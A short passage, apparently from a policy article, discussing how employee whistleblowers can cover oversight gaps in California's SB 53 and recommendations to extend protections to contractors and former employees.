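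Employees can fill some of the remaining gaps, since they may know that managers have relabelled a project or ignored a worrying result. The November recommendations would extend California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53 in the same round of amendments that added the good-faith exception. Restoring contractors' protection would be especially useful for compute used by suppliers, because the people who know what happened may not work for the developer.
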